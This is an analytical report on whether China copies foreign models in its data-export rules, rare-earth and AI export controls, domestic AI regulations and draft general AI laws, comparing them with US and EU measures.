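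Enforcement has become tougher over the same period. Arnold & Porter's *China Data Privacy and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes new rules on compliance audits and amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that raised penalties and extended its reach abroad. China Briefing's *Lessons From the RMB 10 Million Ctrip PIPL Fine* (2026) reported in July that the travel company Ctrip had been fined 10 million yuan for illegally exporting personal data. HexCode's *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (2026) describes a batch of cases that the CAC publicised in September, which included unlawful transfers through computer applications.

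Draft rules would place further duties on large companies. One set would make major platforms keep personal data in state-vetted data centres, according to Geopolitechs' *China drafts rule requiring big tech to store personal data*. Another, from August 2026, would require companies that handle data on a large scale to register and set up an oversight committee, as China Briefing's *China Large-Scale PI Processors* (2026) explains.

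The CAC plans to keep tightening personal data protection while making cross-border transfers more efficient. Its programme for 2026 to 2030 includes stricter enforcement against apps that collect too much data, as well as more negative lists and industry-specific guidance, according to MLex's *China maps out tougher personal-data protections, more efficient cross-border regime* (2025). Carmakers received such guidance in February 2026.

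Li and Chen argued that the 2024 changes served China's economic recovery and diplomacy, and did not show that China was moving towards the EU's approach. Later changes mostly support this view, since they made routine data exports easier while the CAC kept control over which data needed its approval. But Li and Chen's theory may be too broad if looser and tighter rules both count as cyber sovereignty. It would be much harder to reconcile with a Chinese system of adequacy decisions or a regulator independent of the government.

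## Does China copy the export controls used against it?

China has modelled some of its export controls on American ones, most clearly in the rare-earth rules it announced in October 2025. An export control requires a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods or technology abroad. Chinese officials borrowed foreign securities, antitrust and data protection rules mainly because they wanted rules that would work at home, but they also wanted export controls they could use against the United States.

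### Answering a rival in kind

A state sometimes copies a rival's policy instrument to respond to that rival, which one might call retaliatory borrowing. The state needs few study trips or translations, because its own companies learn how the rule works when they are subject to it. Having the same rule gives the state something to trade away and makes it awkward for the rival to call the instrument illegitimate. This differs from how policies usually spread, because the original user would much prefer that nobody copied the instrument.

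Port fees are a simple example. The United States planned to charge special fees on Chinese ships from 14 October 2025. According to Geopolitechs' *China's New Restriction on Rare Earths*, China announced on 10 October that it would charge special fees on American ships, also from 14 October.

Retaliation doesn't always involve copying. Also on 10 October, SAMR announced an antitrust investigation of Qualcomm over its purchase of an Israeli chip designer. The timing suggests retaliation, but China had used its antitrust law for years.

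### Lists, laws and blocking rules

China built most of its legal defences against foreign sanctions and export controls in 2020 and 2021, after the United States restricted sales to the telecoms company Huawei. Three of them appear to follow foreign models.

| Chinese measure | Apparent model | What matches | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable entity list (September 2020) | US Entity List | A public blacklist of foreign organisations | The American list limits what an organisation can buy from the United States, while the Chinese one can bar it from trading with China or investing there |
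| Export Control Law (October 2020) | US export regulations | Lists of goods and of suspect buyers, plus a power to control unlisted goods | The Chinese law allows "reciprocal" measures against countries that abuse their own export controls |
| Blocking rules (January 2021) | EU Blocking Statute (1996) | Companies must report foreign restrictions within 30 days and can sue those who comply with them | The EU names the foreign laws in advance, while China decides case by case |

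Despite its similar name, China's unreliable entity list works more like a trade and investment ban than like the US Entity List. China announced the idea in May 2019, about two weeks after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, so it was fairly clearly a response. In October 2025, China listed TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart and had exposed the foreign components in a Huawei AI processor. The listing bars Chinese organisations from doing business with TechInsights or giving it data.

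China's separate list of buyers under its Export Control Law is a closer match for the Entity List. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) added 16 American organisations to it in April 2025. It added 14 from the EU in 2026, according to CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control*.

The Export Control Law also had domestic precedents. From the late 1990s, China had regulated exports that could help build missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, largely following lists that groups of supplier countries had agreed on. Many of the features that the law shares with American regulations also appear in those earlier controls. The clause on reciprocal measures is better evidence of the drafters' intentions, because it provides for a dispute with a country that uses export controls against China.

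China's blocking rules probably borrow from the EU, another target of American sanctions. The EU wrote its blocking statute in 1996 to protect European companies from US sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. The Chinese rules combine the same duty to report, ban on compliance, exemption procedure and right to sue. However, the resemblance and the dates alone reach only the second of the four steps of evidence.

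### How the rare-earth rules work

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, including several that manufacturers need to make strong magnets. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply. On 9 October 2025, MOFCOM published six notices that tightened controls on rare earths, batteries and very hard materials such as synthetic diamond. One of them, Notice 61, claimed control over goods that foreign companies make and sell outside China.

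American law has long made similar claims, in two main ways:

- The "de minimis" rule covers a foreign product that contains more than a minimum share of controlled American content. The usual minimum is 25 per cent of the product's value, or 10 per cent for a few embargoed countries. For some sensitive goods there is no minimum.
- The "foreign direct product" rule covers a foreign product made with certain American technology or software, or in a plant that depends on equipment made with it. The product need not contain any American parts. In 2020, the United States used this rule to stop a Taiwanese manufacturer from making advanced chips for Huawei.

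*Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* contains equivalents of American export controls. A foreign company needs a Chinese licence to export certain magnets, parts that contain them, and coating materials used in chipmaking if listed Chinese rare earths make up at least 0.1 per cent of the product's value. It also needs a licence to export listed goods made with Chinese rare-earth technology, whatever the share of Chinese rare earths in them. Items that originated in China remain under control after they leave the country, as American items do under American law.

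Suppose a German factory makes a rotor, the spinning part of an electric motor, and sells it to an American carmaker for 200 euros. Its magnets contain dysprosium from China worth 30 cents:

Chinese share = 0.30 ÷ 200 = 0.15%

The German company would need MOFCOM's permission to ship the rotor to the United States. The usual American threshold is 25 per cent, so American rules would cover a 200-euro product only if it contained more than 50 euros' worth of controlled American content. China's threshold is 250 times lower, at 0.1 per cent, but a rare-earth rule with a 25 per cent threshold would cover very few products, since most contain only traces of these metals.

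Under Notice 61, officials should normally refuse licences for foreign military users, companies on China's blacklists, and subsidiaries at least half owned by those companies. They should decide case by case if the buyer wants the goods for advanced chips or for AI research with potential military uses.

The clause on subsidiaries looks like a direct response to a US rule. Cui notes in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* that on 29 September, ten days before the Chinese notices, the United States extended its blacklists to companies at least half owned by listed ones. MOFCOM condemned the rule about an hour after it was announced. China probably could not have prepared six notices full of technical specifications in ten days, but it had time to add a clause.

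### A truce with an expiry date

The rules on foreign-made goods were due to take effect on 1 December 2025 but never did. Chinese and American negotiators reached a deal on 30 October. MOFCOM suspended Notice 61 on 7 November, according to ChemRadar's *Announcement No. 61 of 2025 of the Ministry of Commerce* (2025). The suspension was to last until 10 November 2026, according to a February 2026 report by JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency. The United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries for a year under the same deal.

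On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension was due to end, MOFCOM extended it to 10 January 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that the ministry gave no further details and that the two governments were still negotiating a lasting trade deal. Global Trade Alert, which tracks trade measures, now lists 11 January as the date Notice 61 will apply.

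Each side shelved its rule in return for the other's restraint, as one would expect of retaliatory borrowing, but China kept some controls in force. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that exporters in China still need licences for seven rare earths under rules from April 2025. China has also suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027, but still forbids sales to the American military, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). These remaining controls suggest that China also wants a permanent licensing system, whatever Washington does.

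### Would any state have written the same rules?

There is a reasonable case that China would have arrived at similar controls without copying the United States, because the two countries faced similar problems. If a licence requirement covers only exports from China, a foreign factory can buy Chinese dysprosium, turn it into magnets and sell them to an arms manufacturer. A MOFCOM spokesperson said that foreign organisations had been doing much the same. To prevent this, a government has to extend its controls to foreign-made goods that contain the material and decide how much of it a product must contain to be covered. It also has to stop others from using its technology to set up production elsewhere.

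But other states with similar power haven't generally claimed control over goods abroad. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, but the Dutch government mainly controls what leaves its own territory. European governments have objected to American claims over goods outside the United States since at least 1982, when Washington tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. China itself limited rare-earth exports through quotas until 2015 without claiming control over what foreign factories made from them.

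Chinese law changed only after the United States had used its rules heavily against Chinese companies. Article 49 of China's regulations on dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) gave the commerce ministry power over some foreign-made products from December 2024. Geopolitechs' *China's New Export Control Regulations* argued at the time that the American rules had "inspired" the provision. Covington's *China Promulgates New Dual-Use Export Control Regulations* (2024) found it unclear whether or how the ministry would use the power. Notice 61 then set out rules for using it, and Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) also compares these with the American rules.

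Geopolitechs matches each part of Notice 61's scope to a clause in the US export regulations. It also sees American influence in a companion notice, which bars Chinese citizens from helping foreign rare-earth producers without a licence, much as the United States bars Americans from supporting advanced chipmaking in China. However, Geopolitechs overstates the match on chip thresholds. Notice 61 singles out logic chips of 14 nanometres or below, which is close to the American limit, but its threshold for memory chips is 256 layers, twice the American one.

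Officials have been more open about why they introduced the rules than about where the method came from. According to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025), a MOFCOM spokesperson presented the October rules as a response both to the diversion of Chinese materials and to the American rule of 29 September. The law firm Han Kun also saw them as a targeted reply to the United States, and as a further step in building China's own system. Neither account establishes that the drafters worked from the American text. But MOFCOM plainly knew the American rules well, and the Chinese rules combine content, technology and origin in a way too similar to the American ones for independent invention to be a good explanation. China very probably took the method from the United States, though its need to control rare earths came from its own position.

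### The proposal on AI technology

The evidence of copying is weaker for AI. On 16 October 2026, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to a catalogue of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence. MOFCOM's Announcement No. 48 (2026) lists 23 in AI, covering large models, computing clusters, information processing and agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). The rest concern solar power and biomedicine.

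Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, describes the details. The draft would ban exports of models trained on what China classes as "core data", and of high-performance agents built for defence, critical infrastructure or central government work. It would require a licence for the core technology of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it.
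- It has at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training.
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

An agent technology would need a licence if, for example, it could reliably choose among 200 or more outside tools.

The exemptions are broad. The controls do not cover technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. The open version of Moonshot's Kimi K3 would therefore be exempt, even though the model exceeds two trillion parameters, while Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0 would be covered. A company publishing restricted technology for the first time would still need a licence, though MOFCOM's spokesperson promised nearly automatic approval. Foreigners could still use restricted Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces. Installing such a model on computers abroad would count as an export,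 but licensing would be easier if the developer used its own cloud.

Some duties began at once. Until the final catalogue takes effect, companies must register with MOFCOM before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use there, or let it come under foreign control, and they must name the recipient and the intended use. They must also register transfers already under way. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November.

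MOFCOM's spokesperson called the revision routine and said it targeted no country. The spokesperson added that major economies all controlled such technologies to some extent and that China had referred to "common international practice". That phrase is close to the Party's approved formula for borrowing and identifies no source. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) links the proposal to competition with Washington, but not to a particular American rule. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) give the domestic reason that China now has advanced technology of its own to protect.

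Rong offers a more specific domestic explanation. Manus, which had developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and the American company Meta agreed to buy it that December for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August. The new registration duty covers cases like this, in which Chinese technology passes to a foreign owner.

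The most likely American precedent is a rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. According to Caixin Global's *Detailed Explanation of New US Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025), it covered chips and the weights, or parameters, of advanced AI models. It applied to closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations and exempted open ones. The shared number and exemption don't necessarily point to borrowing, because 10²⁶ is a round figure that also appears in other American AI rules, including California's, and export controls in many countries exempt published technology. The Trump administration had also dropped the rule in May 2025, so China wasn't responding to it as it had to the rule on subsidiaries.

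The catalogue is a Chinese instrument that dates from 2001 and belongs to a different legal system from the rare-earth controls. China used the catalogue to restrict exports of recommendation algorithms in August 2020, while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. The AI proposal also leaves out the most American parts of Notice 61. It sets no threshold for Chinese content in foreign goods, and MOFCOM says it doesn't cover products made with the listed technologies. An American company that legally acquired a restricted Chinese model could therefore sell software it wrote using the model without asking Beijing for permission.

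## Did China's first AI rules have foreign models?

China issued five major sets of AI rules between December 2021 and April 2026, and none seems to have had a foreign template. They cover recommendation algorithms (effective March 2022), AI-generated media, which the rules call "deep synthesis" (January 2023), generative AI services (August 2023), labels on AI content (September 2025) and human-like companion services (July 2026). Chinese officials often learned about a technology's risks from foreign events and research, but they took most of their remedies from China's existing internet rules.

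### Recommendation algorithms

The rule on recommendation algorithms grew out of a dispute over Toutiao, a ByteDance news app that used an algorithm to choose stories for each reader. In December 2016, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the magazine *Caijing* that the company did not want to teach its users values and did not need an editor-in-chief. The *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, replied in an editorial that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief more than ever. In April 2018, the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

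Sheehan traces the core of the 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms to this dispute. The Party had always been able to hold a person responsible for promoting a story, but Toutiao let software decide which stories to promote. In December 2019, the CAC issued a rule on online content that told platforms to use their algorithms to present "positive" information and to adjust lists of trending topics by hand. The 2022 rule contains both demands. Because the same agency wrote both rules, two years apart, it is hard to doubt that these clauses originated in China, even without a drafter's testimony.

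The rule also gives users some rights that look European. They can turn off recommendations, delete the tags an app uses to profile them, and ask for an explanation when an algorithm seriously affects their interests. But the right to an explanation also appears in China's Personal Information Protection Law, which legislators passed a week before the CAC published its draft rule in August 2021. The final rule names that law as one of its legal bases, so a European idea may have reached the CAC through a Chinese statute. The law also contains the rule's ban on unreasonable price differences, which is Chinese in origin.

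The clause protecting delivery workers has the best-documented domestic origin. Official documents from the summer of 2021 support the advisers' account that it came from the outcry over the *Renwu* exposé. On 7 July, the State Council asked delivery platforms to improve the algorithms that assign orders and set pay. Later that month, seven agencies led by SAMR and the CAC told food-delivery companies to use a "moderate algorithm" instead of "the strictest algorithm". The CAC's draft followed in August.

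American writing on algorithms also reached Chinese readers. A Chinese commentary translated by CSIS, an American think tank, borrows the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's phrase "weapons of math destruction" to describe recommendation algorithms. Lucero's *美国算法治理政策与实施进路* surveys American approaches to governing algorithms for a Chinese law journal. Chinese lawyers could therefore follow the American debate without reading English, but this writing doesn't connect any American proposal to a clause in the Chinese rule.

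### Where did the algorithm registry come from?

The algorithm registry is the best test of foreign influence on these rules because its possible sources include a specific foreign precedent. The 2022 rule requires companies to register any recommendation algorithm that has "public opinion properties" or could mobilise people. Within ten working days of starting the service, a company must file the algorithm's name, type and use, along with a self-assessment report.

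The CAC published the first batch of registry entries in August 2022, with short, non-technical descriptions, but it collects much more information than that. According to Sheehan, the registry's user manual shows that companies must list the datasets they trained the algorithm on and disclose whether the data includes biometric features or people's identities.

A possible foreign precedent is New York City's algorithm directory, which an expert mentioned during the CAC's consultations. The city's mayor had ordered agencies to disclose the algorithms they used to make decisions. One entry describes a model that assesses teachers by comparing their pupils' results with predictions based on the pupils' past achievement, economic disadvantage and other factors. The public entries in the New York and Chinese registries look much alike.

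The earliest public call Sheehan found for a Chinese algorithm registry dates from 2016. A student had died after receiving bogus medical treatment found through an advertisement on Baidu, China's main search engine. At a forum on the scandal, the legal scholar Liu Deliang proposed a registry that would include Baidu's algorithms. Liu argued that without one, neither the public nor regulators could tell whether Baidu had altered its search results for money.

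China had also long required companies and individuals to file information with the government, a practice called *bei'an*. These filings cover construction projects, books and the colour of people's cars. Non-commercial websites have to file too, and in 2019 the CAC created a filing system for blockchain services.

| Possible source | Evidence for it | Step reached |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's directory | It came first, its entries look similar, and an expert mentioned it to the CAC | Third, but only just: the drafters heard of it, and no record shows that they studied it |
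| Liu Deliang's proposal | It came first and covered private companies | Second |
| Chinese filing systems | They came first, the CAC ran one itself, and the new rule reuses wording from an earlier CAC rule | Third: the CAC plainly knew its own rules |

The reused wording is the strongest item in the table. Angela Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* lists the CAC's earlier rules on security assessments, including one from November 2018 for internet services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity". Nearly the same phrase defines which algorithms a company must register. The phrase is unusual enough that it is unlikely to have been invented twice, and the CAC wrote both rules. Sheehan also thinks that the self-assessment reports probably follow the 2018 model.

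The claim about New York ranks above Liu's on this scale because of the expert's remark, but a passing mention may have had no effect. China's filing tradition explains why companies have to register, what triggers the duty and who runs the system, none of which New York's directory can explain because it covers only government agencies.

The filing tradition explains less well why the CAC published descriptions of the algorithms, which earlier Chinese registries had not done. If New York contributed anything, it was probably this public disclosure. But the idea could also have come from within China, since Liu had called for compulsory public disclosure of companies' algorithms in a 2019 newspaper interview. The available evidence does not show which of them, if either, the CAC had in mind.

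### From "deepfakes" to "deep synthesis"

Foreign influence on the deep synthesis rule is clearest in how China first understood the problem. The word "deepfake" comes from the username of someone on the American website Reddit who put female celebrities' faces into pornographic films in 2017. Chinese journalists translated the word and relied on American sources to explain it, including New York University researchers and a fake video of Barack Obama made by BuzzFeed and the director Jordan Peele.

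In a May 2020 report, Tencent's research institute called "deepfake" an "amateur and unscientific" name for AI-generated media in general and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. Tencent could use the technology in its films, games and social media, so it had good reason to prefer a term that didn't sound like fraud. Sheehan found no earlier use of "deep synthesis" in Chinese state media. The Party's Central Committee still wrote "deepfakes" when it called for regulation in December 2020, but the CAC's January 2022 draft used Tencent's term.

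It is unclear whether Tencent lobbied for the change or the CAC adopted a term that was becoming common. Regulators had been worried mainly about face-swapping, but Tencent's report described many other uses, and the final rule covers AI-generated text, images, sound, video and "virtual scenes". Sheehan raises the possibility that a report meant to soften regulation helped to widen it, though he notes that the CAC may have planned a broad rule anyway.

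The 2022 rule's main duties already existed in China, although a drafter could have learned about American and European bills from Tencent's report. In August 2019, a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store and caused a privacy scandal. About two months later, the CAC and two other agencies banned the use of deep learning to create "fake news" and required conspicuous labels on fabricated audio and video. The 2022 rule developed these duties. It requires providers to put a digital watermark in everything they generate or edit, and to add a visible label if the content might mislead the public.

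### Why did the generative AI rule become looser?

OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the CAC and its partners signed the deep synthesis rule. The rule already covered machine-written text, but its drafters had not expected anything so capable or popular. In April 2023, the CAC published draft rules on generative AI, which Angela Zhang calls the first comprehensive proposal of its kind in any country. The EU was still negotiating its AI Act, so the CAC had no finished foreign law on the subject to adapt.

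The final version of July 2023 was much less demanding for companies. The table draws on comparisons by Angela Zhang, by PwC in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023), and in ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*.

| Subject | April draft | July final version |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
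| Illegal output | Providers must retrain the model within three months to prevent it | No fixed deadline |
| Profiles of users | Banned | No general ban |
| Users who misuse the service | Providers must suspend or end their service, even for breaches of business or social ethics | Providers can warn them or limit functions, and the duty covers only illegal acts |
| Penalties created by the rule | Include fines and an end to the service | Include suspension, but no fines or permanent end to the service |

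The change to the training data clause matters most. A large language model learns from so much text that no company can guarantee all of it is true. A single false document could have put a provider in breach under the April wording, but the July wording lets a provider defend itself by showing that it took reasonable steps. The final version's exemptions for research and non-public services reduced the burden further.

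Angela Zhang attributes the loosening mainly to the state of China's economy. Growth was weak in 2023, youth unemployment passed 20 per cent that June, and an earlier crackdown had wiped more than a trillion dollars off the value of Chinese technology companies. In her account, the final rule was largely a signal to investors. It restated many existing duties without defining them. It bars companies from infringing intellectual property when they train a model, for instance, but does not define infringement. Because several agencies had to agree on the text, investors could take it as a sign that the officials who favoured growth had won the argument.

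This fits with the NDRC joining the rule's signatories. Foreign competition probably mattered too. Angela Zhang points out that American limits on chip exports had intensified the rivalry between the two countries and made Chinese officials less willing to burden their own companies. American companies and export controls thus influenced the rule, though none of its text came from them.

### How the registry became close to a licence

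Chinese regulation was stricter in practice than the July text suggests. The text required providers to complete the security assessments and algorithm filings that earlier rules had introduced. But regulators began accepting a filing only once they were satisfied that the model was safe. Companies that had once filed after launching a service now had to wait for approval before launching.

At first, companies and officials settled what "safe" meant in informal exchanges. In October 2023, TC260 published a draft standard with numerical tests:

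- Training data: less than 4 per cent of each dataset could be objectionable.
- Answers: more than 90 per cent of a model's answers to sensitive prompts had to be acceptable. These prompts covered politics, ideology, race and gender, among other subjects.
- Refusals: the draft limited the share of questions on sensitive topics that a model could refuse to answer.

A model tested on 1,000 sensitive prompts needed at least 901 acceptable answers. The limit on refusals stopped a company from passing by making its model decline every difficult question.

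TC260 then changed its draft, just as the CAC had changed the rule. According to ChinAI, the first version required companies to keep a blacklist of data sources and never train on them, but later versions dropped this requirement. The standard still turned the July rule's vague duties into specific requirements that a company could fail to meet.

Angela Zhang calls the result a licensing requirement and says no other country had one for generative AI services. It applies only to services that could influence public opinion, so it doesn't cover many business tools. Chinese lawyers disagree about the filing's legal character. Liu Tianlong (2025) describes the disputes in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* and argues that filing should count as a factual act of administration, meaning that it would record information instead of granting permission. That description fits the original registry better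 than the one generative AI companies have faced since 2023. The distinction is important because the Party, in its 2014 decision on law, told agencies not to add to companies' duties without a basis in higher-ranking law.

The evidence for a domestic origin is stronger for the registry's use as a licensing system than for its creation. Officials already had a filing system that they could use to license models by delaying acceptance of filings, so they didn't need to copy a foreign licensing system. The subjects they tested also reflect the CAC's concern with online content.

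### Labels and technical standards

China's 2025 labelling rule built on earlier Chinese rules. The CAC had required labels on some synthetic media in 2019, extended the requirement in the deep synthesis rule, and clarified the watermarks in a 2023 technical standard. The EU's AI Act also requires labels on some AI content, but the European Commission didn't propose it until 2021, so it can't be the source of China's basic requirement. Later European work could have influenced the details.

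The timing of the standard was new in 2025. Companies had waited months after the generative AI rule for TC260 to explain how to test their models, but the labelling rule and a national standard containing its technical details took effect together on 1 September. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) reports that Chinese specialists celebrated this as a "pioneering breakthrough". The paper doesn't trace the labelling rule to a foreign one, and the series of earlier Chinese rules is enough to explain why it exists.

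### Was China first to regulate AI companions?

The rules on human-like companion services are different because American states had already acted. New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's on 1 January 2026. China published its draft on 27 December 2025 and its final rules on 10 April 2026, and the final rules took effect on 15 July. They may be the first nationwide rules written specifically for AI companions. California's law was not the first, although Scannell says in *Life imitates art with AI companions* that it was. According to the National Law Review, New York's law was one of the first, and California's adopted similar provisions.

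*价值嵌入与程序防御*, by Fudan University researcher Xin Yanyan (2026), gives the most detailed comparison. It uses the Chinese draft, the right version for judging what the drafters might have taken from abroad.

| Subject | New York | California | Chinese draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders | That the user is talking to a machine, at the start and every three hours | Where a user might be misled; for minors, also a reminder every three hours to take a break | At first use, at each new login and on signs of dependence; also a reminder to take a break after two hours |
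| Risk of suicide | Refer the user to a crisis service | The same, with annual reports to the state from July 2027 | A human takes over the conversation and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Emotional dependence | No rule | No rule | Companies must not design services to replace social contact or create addiction |
| Enforcement | The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Regulators review security assessments and can suspend the service |

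The reminders are the best sign of borrowing. Singer and Sheehan write that the similarities with California "might not be a coincidence", because Chinese specialists follow American regulation closely and often adapt parts they find useful. That fairly describes the specialists' habits, but it isn't evidence about this draft. The intervals also differ, and a reminder to take a break is an obvious remedy for excessive use. The claim reaches the second step and could reach the third if someone showed that the drafters had studied either law.

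Chinese lawyers knew the American laws by the spring of 2026. Han Kun told its clients that China was not alone in making special rules, and cited both states. *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), by King & Wood Mallesons, compares California's law with the Chinese draft. Both firms published after the CAC had issued the final rules, so their comparisons don't show what its drafters had read.

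There is firmer evidence that a death in the United States helped put the subject on China's agenda. A teenager in Florida killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot made by Character.AI, and his mother sued the company. Singer and Sheehan say Chinese policy discussions frequently cite the case. In September 2025, TC260 listed dependence on human-like AI as a risk in its AI safety framework. California's governor didn't sign the state's law until October, so Chinese officials had identified the problem before that law was finished, though they could have read the bill, which was public from January.

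The bill's first version is a slightly more plausible source than the finished law. As Xin notes, it would have banned chatbots from giving minors rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that can make a product addictive. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that there was too little evidence of addiction to justify the ban, and legislators removed it. Although a Chinese drafter might have taken the general idea from the abandoned clause, China already limited the time that minors could spend on video games and required mobile internet providers to offer a "minor mode". The companion rules extended these tools to AI, and both the published draft and the final text cite China's regulation on protecting minors online as a legal basis.

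The final rules moved closer to the American approach in one respect. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) explains that the CAC dropped the requirement that a human take over conversations about suicide. Companies must now take "necessary intervention measures", provide help, and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The newsletter attributes such changes to the difficulty of applying the draft at scale. A service with millions of users would have needed trained staff ready to enter private conversations at any hour. Practical objections can therefore make two countries' rules more alike even if neither copied the other.

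In other respects, the two approaches moved further apart. The final Chinese rules ban companies from offering minors virtual partners or relatives, which neither American law does. They also narrow the scope to services that provide continuous emotional interaction, and exempt tools such as tutoring bots. While the draft was under revision, Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps write TC260's standards, suggested counting a conversation as emotional if it met two of three conditions: the AI was actively detecting the user's emotions, what it detected affected its answers, and it wrote in a structured, empathetic style.

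Companies also have to use the algorithm registry, a requirement King & Wood Mallesons notes in the draft. Users in California can sue a company, while China's main safeguard is again an assessment and a filing that officials can examine.

### "Control, harness, govern"

Sheehan describes China's approach to AI as "control, harness, govern", modeled on its own handling of the internet. The five rules fit this description reasonably well. The CAC began by trying to control how algorithms and synthetic media affected public information. The July 2023 changes helped companies develop a technology that the state wanted to harness for growth. The companion rules govern a wider set of harms, including emotional dependence and suicide, that have little to do with political content.

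Angela Zhang's research supports the link with internet regulation. She counts more than 30 Chinese regulations on online content since the State Council's basic measures on internet services, and traces the CAC's use of security assessments from news services in 2017 to generative AI in 2023. At each stage, the CAC extended a procedure its staff already knew. This also helps explain how China could regulate AI so early, since it didn't have to design a system from scratch or wait for another country to finish one.

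Sheehan searched Chinese sources for each rule's terms, a method that may favour domestic explanations because it can miss foreign ideas that came up only in meetings. His account is strongest where the CAC reused its own wording or procedures, as it did with the registry. It is weaker for the companion rules, because some of their duties are much like those in the American laws, which came first.

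## What would a general Chinese AI law take from Europe?

China has no general AI law, so the best evidence of what one might contain comes from drafts by legal scholars and from the government's legislative plans. The scholars took the idea of sorting AI by risk from the EU's AI Act, the obvious foreign template, but many of their detailed rules come from existing Chinese law. The government has promised a comprehensive law but has not published a draft or a date.

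### The European Act and its delay

The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, bans a few uses of AI, including some kinds of social scoring. It permits high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants or running medical devices, under conditions. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the main conditions are that a provider must manage risks, check its data, keep records, allow human oversight, and make the system accurate and secure. The Act also requires disclosure for chatbots and AI-generated media, and it imposes few or no duties on providers of most other software.

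The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers must document their models, inform companies that build on them, respect copyright and summarise the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, record serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply.

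Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. On 29 June, the Council of the EU gave final approval to postponing them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products, according to its *Timeline*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before the duties began.

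The EU also made parts of the Act stricter. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the same amendments expanded the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office. The Slovenian regulator AKOS says that since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

### Three Chinese drafts

A team led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) published a model AI law in August 2023 and a second version in April 2024. Under its "negative list" system, a national regulator would list AI activities according to their importance and the harm that an attack or misuse could cause. Companies would need permission for listed activities and would only have to register the rest. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, June 2025) keeps this system. Hong Yanqing, the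 legal scholar who helps write TC260's standards, is one of its authors.

Another group published its own draft in March 2024. Its seven members included Zhang Linghan, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, and an engineer from CAICT, the ministry think tank that helped the CAC study algorithms. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang Linghan, Yang Jianjun and colleagues, 2024) imposes its heaviest duties on "critical AI", which covers AI used in critical infrastructure, AI that significantly affects people's life, freedom or dignity, and the largest foundation models, on which other companies build products. The draft gives no size threshold for these models.

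| Subject | EU AI Act | CASS model law | Zhang Linghan's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Banned, high-risk, disclosure duties, everything else | On or off the negative list | Critical AI and the rest |
| Licensing | No general licence; providers must show that high-risk systems comply | Permission for listed activities, registration for others | Only where another law or regulation requires it; registration for critical AI |
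| General or foundation models | Documentation for all, safety duties for the largest | Risk management, help for downstream developers, outside supervision | Yearly risk assessments for the largest |
| Liability for harm | Mostly left to other laws | Protection from some copyright and other intellectual property claims for providers that take set precautions | Providers of critical AI must prove they were not at fault |
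| Regulator | National authorities and the AI Office | A new national agency, with local counterparts | Existing ministries under a coordinating body |
| Open source | Some exemptions, but none for models with systemic risk | Tax breaks, and reduced or no liability under conditions | Exempt if free |

Nanjing University's law school released the third draft, "AI Basic Law 1.0", on 9 April 2026. At 13 pages, it is less than half as long as the other two. AI Safety in China reports that the draft's lead author, Chen Kun, wants a short basic law alongside three separate laws on risk, innovation and the public sector. The draft therefore leaves most details to lower-ranking rules.

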